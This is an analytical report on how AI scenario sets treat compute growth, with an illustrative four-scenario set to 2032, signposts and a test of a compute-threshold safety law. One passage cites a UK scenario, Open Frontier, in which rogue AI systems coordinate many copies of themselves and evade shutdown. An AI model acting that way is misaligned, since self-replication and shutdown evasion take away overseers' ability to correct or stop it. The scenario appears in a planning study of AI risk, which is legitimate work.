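The 1.25x figure also describes electric power, which grows more slowly than computing. Epoch AI assumes that chips in 2030 will do four times as much work per watt, a gain of about 1.26x a year. At that rate, 1.25x growth in power would mean nearly 1.6x growth in computing. The makers chose gigawatts because policymakers have to plan electricity grids. This measure makes China's share look larger because its chips are less efficient. China has about 11.5% of the world's AI compute by power but only 5% in H100-equivalents.

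In an epilogue, Europe changes course and reaches 15% of world compute by 2031, compared with about 5% in the main story. The world total is the same in both. The writers argue that chip factories already run close to capacity, so a data centre built in Europe takes chips that would have gone elsewhere, mostly to the United States.

That holds as long as chips are the tightest constraint. If investors had withdrawn by 2030 and factories had spare capacity, European public money could add to the world total, and Europe could reach a 15% share with far fewer chips. The case for a European building programme would then look quite different, but Europe 2031 does not include this scenario.

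### CFG's background assumptions

CFG's five scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Arms Race, Diplomacy and Takeoff. They differ in whether AI that automates AI research brings rapid progress or progress levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete.

The think tank started with 25 factors and reduced them to nine, each with a yes-or-no answer. From the 512 possible combinations, the team discarded the implausible and less relevant ones and grouped the rest. Compute growth is not among the nine factors. The only figure for compute is in the definition of a powerful open-weight model, which must have used more than 10²⁷ operations in training.

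CFG's longer list includes possible causes of a compute slowdown, such as chip shortages, a global economic crisis and a Chinese move against Taiwan that cuts off chip exports. CFG classed all of them as "upstream" drivers, partly because they affect the chance that AI will automate its own research, which is one of the nine. This avoids counting the same cause twice. But a blockade of Taiwan and a disappointing generation of models could both lead to the answer "no automated research", and they would call for very different policies.

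The assumptions behind each scenario also cover compute. In Plateau, computing power increases massively, but the supply of high-quality text runs out and AI hits a ceiling. Investors then lose interest. This order of events is almost the reverse of that in the UK's Slow Burn, where a shortage of compute is one cause of AI's slowdown.

In Plateau, one company gambles early in 2027 on a training run five times larger than any public model's. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains and AI shares crash. In the other, it succeeds and the leading chip maker's shares jump by 20%. Investment in compute thus depends on what the last round achieved. In Big AI, by contrast, access to computing power mainly determines how capable a developer's models are, and China lags because it lacks hardware.

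Plateau, CFG's most pessimistic scenario for AI progress, assumed that the largest public models would be trained with well over 10²⁷ operations by mid-2026. The largest known model at that time had used only about 5 × 10²⁶, yet AI advanced very quickly that year.

CFG warns in its background material that growth in training compute may not last. Its later report *AI Preparedness*, which offers twenty policy options for Europe, cautions governments against "betting heavily on a single outcome".

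### How purpose and audience shape the choice

Of the five sets, those with several scenarios describe compute only in words, and those with figures have a single path, as does Epoch AI's forecast in *AI in 2030*. A planner therefore cannot use any of them to compare a world where the compute stock grows 1.5x a year with one where it grows 2.25x.

The OECD and UK sets also lack a future in which training runs grow slowly while AI improves fast. Whenever progress continues or accelerates in these sets, larger training runs contribute to it. Yet 2026 looked partly like the missing case, because training runs had been growing more slowly than their long-run trend while the length of tasks AI could complete was growing faster than before. The laboratories' total compute, however, was still rising quickly.

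Much of the difference between the sets comes from what their makers wanted to know. Ministries mostly need to know what AI will be able to do and who will use it, so they naturally separate their scenarios by capability. CFG selected its factors by asking which ones would change major decisions on policy, investment and research. Forecasters such as Dean need a quantity they can measure and project, because it constrains the rest of their scenario.

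Europe 2031 is meant to persuade. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* reports that many people in European technology are frustrated by Brussels's caution. Daan Juijn, one of the people behind the project, told the magazine that for many readers "we said the quiet part out loud". Holding the world total of computing power constant suits that purpose, because any change in Europe's position then comes from European policy.

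The period covered also matters. AI 2027's forecast ended in 2027, within the years when growth in the compute stock was close to predetermined. Europe 2031 runs three years past 2028, into a period when growth depends on orders nobody has placed yet. Its slowing path is more realistic than a constant rate, but it is only one of several possible paths. The UK office placed both of its slowdowns after 2028, which fits the evidence on existing commitments.

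A scenario set that suits its makers can mislead someone with a different question. If a grid operator borrowed the health department's three scenarios, it would test its investments only against futures in which AI keeps advancing and demand for computing stays high. It would not test the case in which it builds power lines for data centres that never open.

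## Building a scenario set on one growth path or several

If a grid operator's three scenarios of fast AI progress all assume that compute keeps growing, adding three more with the same assumption would still leave out the possibility that growth slows. Scenarios can differ in politics, regulation and adoption and still all fail because they share a false premise.

Suppose, for illustration, that rapid compute growth has a 60% chance of lasting to 2030, and a planner writes six scenarios that all assume it will. However varied they are, they leave out the 40% of futures in which growth slows. Six scenarios also cannot represent every future with fast growth. If they represent 80% of those, the set covers 48% of all futures.

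If the planner replaces one of the six with a slowdown scenario, the remaining five might represent 75% of the fast-growth futures, and the new one might represent half of the slow-growth futures. Coverage would then rise to 65%. On these assumptions, the swap is worthwhile unless growth has more than about a 91% chance of lasting. A chance that high is a reasonable reading of Wack's "almost certainly".

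The calculation is crude because it counts a scenario as representing a future if a plan that works in one would also work in the other, and nobody can measure that precisely. It also treats all futures as equally important, which people worried about severe harm would dispute.

A shared premise can also make a risky action look safe. The Government Office for Science suggests that officials might prioritise actions that are useful in more than one scenario. In a set built on one growth path, an action may be useful in all six scenarios only because compute keeps growing in all six.

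### Three policies that depend on the path

Some laws single out AI models by the compute used to train them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models would exceed higher thresholds on three investment paths.

| Path | Cost of largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | First model above 10²⁸ FLOP |
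|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 61 | 2029 |
| Median | $200 billion | 235 | 2028 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 528 | 2027 |

A regulator with enough staff to assess 60 models would cope on the conservative path but have far too few people on the aggressive one. The difference comes partly from investment, and partly from how many models developers publish each year and how many of those come close to the largest. The total number published affects the count above 10²⁶ more than investment does. Investment more directly affects when the first model passes 10²⁸.

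Electricity grid planning also depends on the growth path. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) models new AI demand for power growing by 15%, 25% or 35% a year from 2025 to 2030. Over five years, these rates multiply demand by 2.0, 3.1 and 4.5. If a grid operator built for the highest rate and demand grew at the lowest, about 70% of the added capacity would stand idle, and other customers might have to pay for it. In the opposite case, data centres would wait years for a connection.

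The third policy is how long a government allows for safety work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement to hold back AI development while companies keep adding compute. In its baseline, compute doubles every six months, research capacity doubles every twelve, and the last, very rapid stage of AI progress takes 18 months at full speed. If that stage requires a fixed amount of research, laboratories would have twice the research capacity after a one-year pause and could finish the stage in about 11 months. The pause would delay the end of the stage by only about five months.

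If compute doubled every two years instead, and research capacity every four, the same pause would postpone the end by about nine months. A government negotiating a pause therefore has to consider chip purchases as well as the pause's length. In the baseline, the probability of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. The lower figure assumes a pause in which compute does not grow. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and *Agreements Have a Clock* uses them as inputs to a scenario, not as estimates.

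### The case for one path

Wack would probably have disliked a set of scenarios that differed only in growth rate. He complained that most scenarios "merely quantify alternative outcomes of obvious uncertainties", such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel. He had learned this at Shell's French company, where his team built four scenarios by combining two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market. The scenarios led only to obvious strategies that contradicted one another. Scenarios with compute growing 1.5x and 2.5x a year would have the same problem, because the reader would learn to build less in one case and more in the other, and would still not know what to do.

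This is a sound objection to numbers without causes. But studying the French uncertainties closely was how Wack and his team began to see what was certain. Compute growth also never changes by itself, so a useful branch starts from a cause and derives the growth rate from it. Two branches could have the same growth rate but different consequences. If growth slows because investors leave, chips become cheap and weak developers fail. If it slows because a war cuts off supply, chips become expensive and whoever already owns them gains power.

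Extra scenarios also take time to write and to read. Wack's team in France found that making four scenarios as detailed as one of Shell's ordinary plans would almost quadruple the work. He later judged his own set of six from 1972 to be "far too many". When a well-known futurist presented another set of six, Wack called it "impenetrable" because managers would not know what to do with it. By that standard, the planner with six scenarios should cut some of them.

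AI 2027 is an example of a team putting all its effort into a single path. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that supporters of such detailed stories think they force critics to say which step they find implausible. Sceptics answer that a story can be implausible even when each step is plausible. Ten independent steps, each 90% likely, have only a 35% chance of all happening. The dates in a single story also become outdated quickly. By April 2026, the AI 2027 team's median estimates had moved later, towards 2030, but by November the group's forecasters expected AI to match the best human researchers during 2027.

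Extra branches add less work than it might seem. If all the scenarios share the same events until 2028, the writers need to describe those years only once. They can also drop a scenario that differs from another only in the details of adoption. Shell handled the workload by building flexible simulation models and having specialists who could quickly work out what each alternative implied.

People who worry about severe harm from AI have a better reason to plan for one path, the fastest, because preparing too late could be much worse for them than preparing too early. A government that prepares for dangerous AI in 2029 has spent some money early if it arrives in 2034, but a government that prepares for 2034 may never get a chance to correct the mistake if it arrives in 2029. If preparing costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 50 units on the fast path, it is worthwhile when that path has more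 than a 2% chance, even if a slower path is far more likely. Safety research and international agreements also take years, so a government cannot wait to see which path the world is on.

This argument justifies including the fastest path in the set and giving it extra weight. It justifies leaving out the other paths only if the measures that work on the fastest path also work on slower ones. Better protection against the theft of AI models would probably work on both, but inspecting a handful of giant laboratories may not work on slower paths, because slower growth gives their competitors time to catch up.

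Slower growth is not necessarily safer either. In the two UK scenarios where compute shortages slow AI progress, cuts in investment also hold back safety research. In Open Frontier, rogue AI systems have coordinated many copies of themselves and evaded shutdown, although AI remains less capable than skilled people at many tasks. A government that had prepared only for a race between a few rich companies would struggle to deal with this.

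The fastest path also needs a limit. Epoch AI first gave its aggressive path a $2 trillion cluster in 2030, then halved the cost because the path would have required an unreasonable amount of power. Even the reduced version needs about 700 GW for training alone, while Epoch AI expected roughly 100 GW to be available for all AI uses worldwide. It called this path "plausible but unlikely".

### Treatments between the two labels

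Planners can treat compute growth as fixed up to a chosen year and open afterwards. Lead times and existing orders determine that year. In Epoch AI's conservative path, for example, companies finish the clusters already under construction, and then investment levels off. The scenario set must still extend well past the chosen year, because someone deciding in 2027 whether to build a power line needs to know about demand in the 2030s.

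Scenario builders can also set a minimum that holds in every scenario and let the growth rate above it vary. The UK set does this for AI capability, where even the lowest score means AI substantially more capable than the systems of 2026. For compute, the minimum could be the stock that companies will have installed by the end of 2028. A minimum is enough for a planner who only needs to know that some level will be passed, such as a health department preparing for abilities that AI already has. It does not help a grid operator, who can go wrong by overestimating growth as well as by underestimating it.

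It takes less work to write one main path and then test plans against a shock. The Government Office for Science describes three types of shock, one of which is "Things we expect to continue, but what if they do not?" Its example is the expectation that big technology companies will stay at or near the front of AI development. Planners ask whether the shock would make some scenarios more likely, how it would change conditions in their sector, and what they could do in advance to cope.

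The office recommends shock tests for low-probability, high-impact events. A sudden halt to chip production in 2027 fits that description, but a slowdown in 2029 or 2030 is too likely to qualify. If planners treat the slowdown as a shock, they will probably spend only an afternoon on it at the end of the project, after they have built their strategy around growth.

Shell's phantom scenarios are useful when planners expect a disruption but do not know when it will come. Shell's planners delayed the oil disruption by five years, the typical time to bring a new oil facility into service, and by 15 years, the time to pay one off. They considered both delays illusions, but used them to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a disruption that did not come for years. In AI, the equivalent delays might be two years, roughly the time to build a large data centre, and five years, the length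 of Anthropic's lease on its Google chips.

Compute can also be a result of the story's economics. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, calculates compute growth in a loop:

1. Investment pays for chips, data centres and research, which together produce "effective compute", meaning operations adjusted for the quality of the algorithms.
2. More effective compute in training lets AI do a larger share of work tasks. More of it for running models adds to the number of digital workers.
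3. Automation raises economic output, and part of that output goes into further investment in AI.

The model also makes rapid expansion more expensive than gradual expansion. In its basic version, investors know in advance how much compute will be needed for automation. An optional setting makes them uncertain and lets them revise their beliefs as results come in. The modellers expect this uncertainty to reduce investment.

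*GATE* represents investment as the choice of a single planner who wants the best outcome for everyone, so it leaves out panicking lenders and races between companies. It also leaves out the supply of data. But scenario writers can use the loop without the mathematics by estimating, for each year, what AI earns, how much investment that would support, and how much compute the investment would buy. This exposes inconsistent scenarios, such as one in which hardly anybody pays for AI but companies keep building trillion-dollar clusters.

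### A four-scenario set to 2032

Suppose a government ministry is drafting an AI safety law and wants to test it against four scenarios that end in 2032. The scenarios share one path until the end of 2028 and then diverge. The figures are illustrative.

The ministry has to decide which quantity to fix. The world's compute stock is the best candidate, but its level in 2028 still depends partly on spending that year, and forecasters expect spending to grow more slowly or fall. *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (央广网, 2026) reports that JPMorgan expects AI capital spending to almost double to $1.4 trillion in 2027, then nearly level off by early 2028. Morgan Stanley expects growth in cloud companies' spending to drop to 12% in 2028, and Capital Economics projects a fall of about 10% in AI investment.

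The stock of AI computing power was about 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and would reach 79 million by the end of 2027 if it grew 2.3x a year. If spending then rose by 12% and each dollar bought 1.4x as much computing, companies would add about 70 million in 2028, for a total of 150 million. A 10% fall in spending would instead give a total of about 135 million, and continued 2.3x growth about 180 million. Even a disappointing year for investors would therefore change the shared path little, so every scenario in the set uses 150 million.

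The size of the largest training run is harder to forecast. For convenience, the scenario set assumes 10²⁸ FLOP at the end of 2028, about what growth of 3x a year from GPT-6 Astra would give. The figure is not a predetermined element.

Wack regretted that his 1972 scenarios had no names to convey what drove each one, so these have names.

| Scenario | Cause | New chips after 2028 | Compute stock, end of 2032 | Largest training run in 2032 |
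|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying Customers | AI revenue keeps up with investment | Spending rises 20% a year | 1.35 billion | 9 × 10²⁸ |
| Signed Limits | Governments cap training runs | Spending stays level | 850 million | 10²⁸ |
| Cheap Chips | Lenders and investors withdraw | Spending halves, then stays level | 500 million | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Closed Strait | Conflict cuts off chip supply | Supply drops by 80% for two years, then recovers to half | 250 million | 10²⁸ |

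The stock figures are in H100-equivalents and do not account for retired chips. In the three scenarios without a conflict, a dollar buys 1.4x as much computing each year as the year before.

In the Paying Customers scenario, AI agents earn enough to justify each new round of construction. The stock of computing power grows about 1.7x a year, more slowly than before 2028, because chip factories cannot expand any faster. Power is scarce, and disputes over data centres move from local ballots to state and national politics. Only two or three companies can afford the largest training runs. Businesses automate office work quickly, and laboratories have little time to test one model before starting the next.

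Cheap Chips begins when AI companies' revenue for 2028 falls well short of what they promised lenders. At least one leading laboratory runs out of money, and a larger company buys it. Spending halves, but the stock of computing power still grows by about a third each year because prices have fallen. Start-ups, universities and criminals can now rent hardware that only the leading laboratories could afford a few years earlier. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Many businesses adopt AI because it is so cheap. Meanwhile, laboratories lay off safety researchers, and politicians lose interest in the subject.

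In Closed Strait, a conflict over Taiwan stops most exports of advanced chips in 2029. The price of computing time rises sharply. Governments reserve capacity for their armed forces and essential services, so a hospital may lose access to an AI system it relies on. Owners keep old chips running as long as they can, and laboratories put their best people to work on efficiency. The United States and China stop cooperating on safety. AI progress slows, as it does in Cheap Chips, but here hardware is scarce rather than plentiful.

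In Signed Limits, a serious AI accident in 2028 leads the United States, China and their main partners to agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10²⁸ operations. Companies keep buying chips to serve customers, and existing models keep changing how people work. By 2032 the stock of chips is more than five times as large as when the agreement began. The agreement therefore becomes easier to break every year, and if it collapsed, a much larger training run could follow within months. The governments need inspectors who can tell what a data centre is being used for.

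### Signposts

The Government Office for Science advises planners to ask what they would need to measure to know which future they are moving towards. Four measures would distinguish these scenarios reasonably well.

| Signpost | Recent value | Threshold | Points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned capital spending for 2029 at nine large cloud companies | $957 billion in 2026 | Up 15% or more on 2028 | Paying Customers |
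| | | Down 30% or more on 2028 | Cheap Chips |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2028 | $105 billion in August 2026 | Above $400 billion | Paying Customers |
| | | Below $200 billion | Cheap Chips |
| Price of an hour of chip time | Rose by about 30% in early 2026 | Halves within a year | Cheap Chips |
| | | Doubles within three months | Closed Strait |
| Share of world AI compute under a binding cap on training runs | None | More than two-thirds | Signed Limits |

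The $400 billion threshold is close to what revenue would be if it doubled each year from August 2026. The thresholds are judgments, and the ministry should write them down in advance so that nobody can move them to protect a favourite forecast.

A scenario set should also use one source for each measure throughout. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives the figure for the nine cloud companies from the market researcher TrendForce, which has raised its forecast of their spending growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%. According to 央广网, Goldman Sachs expects large AI companies' spending to grow by 50% to $1.2 trillion that year, while the research firm Entext expects growth of only about 25%. The forecasters do not all count the same companies, so switching between them could make spending appear to jump or collapse when only the definition had changed.

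Borrowing gives an earlier warning of a slowdown than spending does. JPMorgan notes that much of the money companies raise in 2027 will pay for projects in 2028. It expects AI companies to sell $450 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026. A sharp drop in bond sales in 2028 would suggest a weak 2029 before any company announced lower spending. Changes in companies' targets may come earlier still. In November 2026, the Chinese company Alibaba said it might lower its goal of building more than 20 GW of data centres.

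Signposts can conflict. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, reports that analysts were trimming their forecasts of AI spending while companies that rent out chips said customers were lined up for years. Both can be true, since today's customers want chips that exist now, while the forecasts cover chips that companies have yet to order. The price of chip time helps to interpret the conflict. If spending falls and the price stays high, companies are probably short of money or equipment, not customers, and investment could recover fairly quickly. If both fall, demand has probably weakened, and Cheap Chips becomes more likely.

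### Testing a compute threshold

The ministry's draft law requires an outside safety assessment before a company releases any model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. The threshold stays the same until 2032.

In Paying Customers, the law covers too many models. Epoch AI's median projection has more than 100 notable models passing 10²⁷ by 2030. It now looks high because it assumed training compute would grow 4.6x a year, but even half that many models would be hard for a new regulator to oversee. Most would also be far behind the leading models by 2032. The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold every year or two, and a ministry with only this scenario would probably write that into the law.

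In Cheap Chips, raising the threshold would be a mistake. Epoch AI cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. After four years, a developer could match a 2028 model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP using just under 10²⁷ FLOP at the slower rate, or little more than 10²⁵ at the faster one. Both are below even the original threshold. Anybody could then release a model as capable as the best of 2028 without an assessment, at a time when hardware is cheap and safety teams are small. Algorithms might improve more slowly with less money for research, but even the slower estimate would let developers avoid the assessment.

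Closed Strait has the same weakness, though fewer developers could exploit it because chips are so scarce. The regulator would have few large models to assess and could examine each one thoroughly. A more serious problem is that the most powerful models might belong to armed forces, which do not release them to the public, so a law that applies only on release would not cover them.

The law fits Signed Limits best, because inspectors already have to measure training runs to enforce the cap. Even there, better algorithms would make models below the cap more dangerous each year, and the assessments would help governments decide when to lower the cap.

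A better draft would keep the compute threshold as a first filter and also let the regulator assess any model that shows dangerous abilities in tests, whatever its training compute. The regulator could do this both when a developer first uses a model internally and when it releases one. The threshold could rise or fall after a review at the end of 2028, when the signposts should have begun to show which scenario is closest.

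The ministry must also decide how many assessors to hire, and when. Chermack and colleagues describe "option games", a method developed by Smit and Moraitis that compares the value of committing early with the value of waiting or investing in stages. One application is an airport that expands in stages because future demand is uncertain. Similarly, the ministry could pass the legal powers now, because legislation is slow and the powers are useful in all four scenarios. It could then hire assessors in stages as the number of large models becomes clearer.

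A phantom scenario shows how long those stages can be. Suppose the break comes two years late and training compute keeps growing at 3x a year until the end of 2030. The largest run would then reach 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP two years earlier than in Paying Customers. If the ministry needed three years to recruit and train each group of assessors, the people it began hiring after the 2028 review would be ready a year too late.
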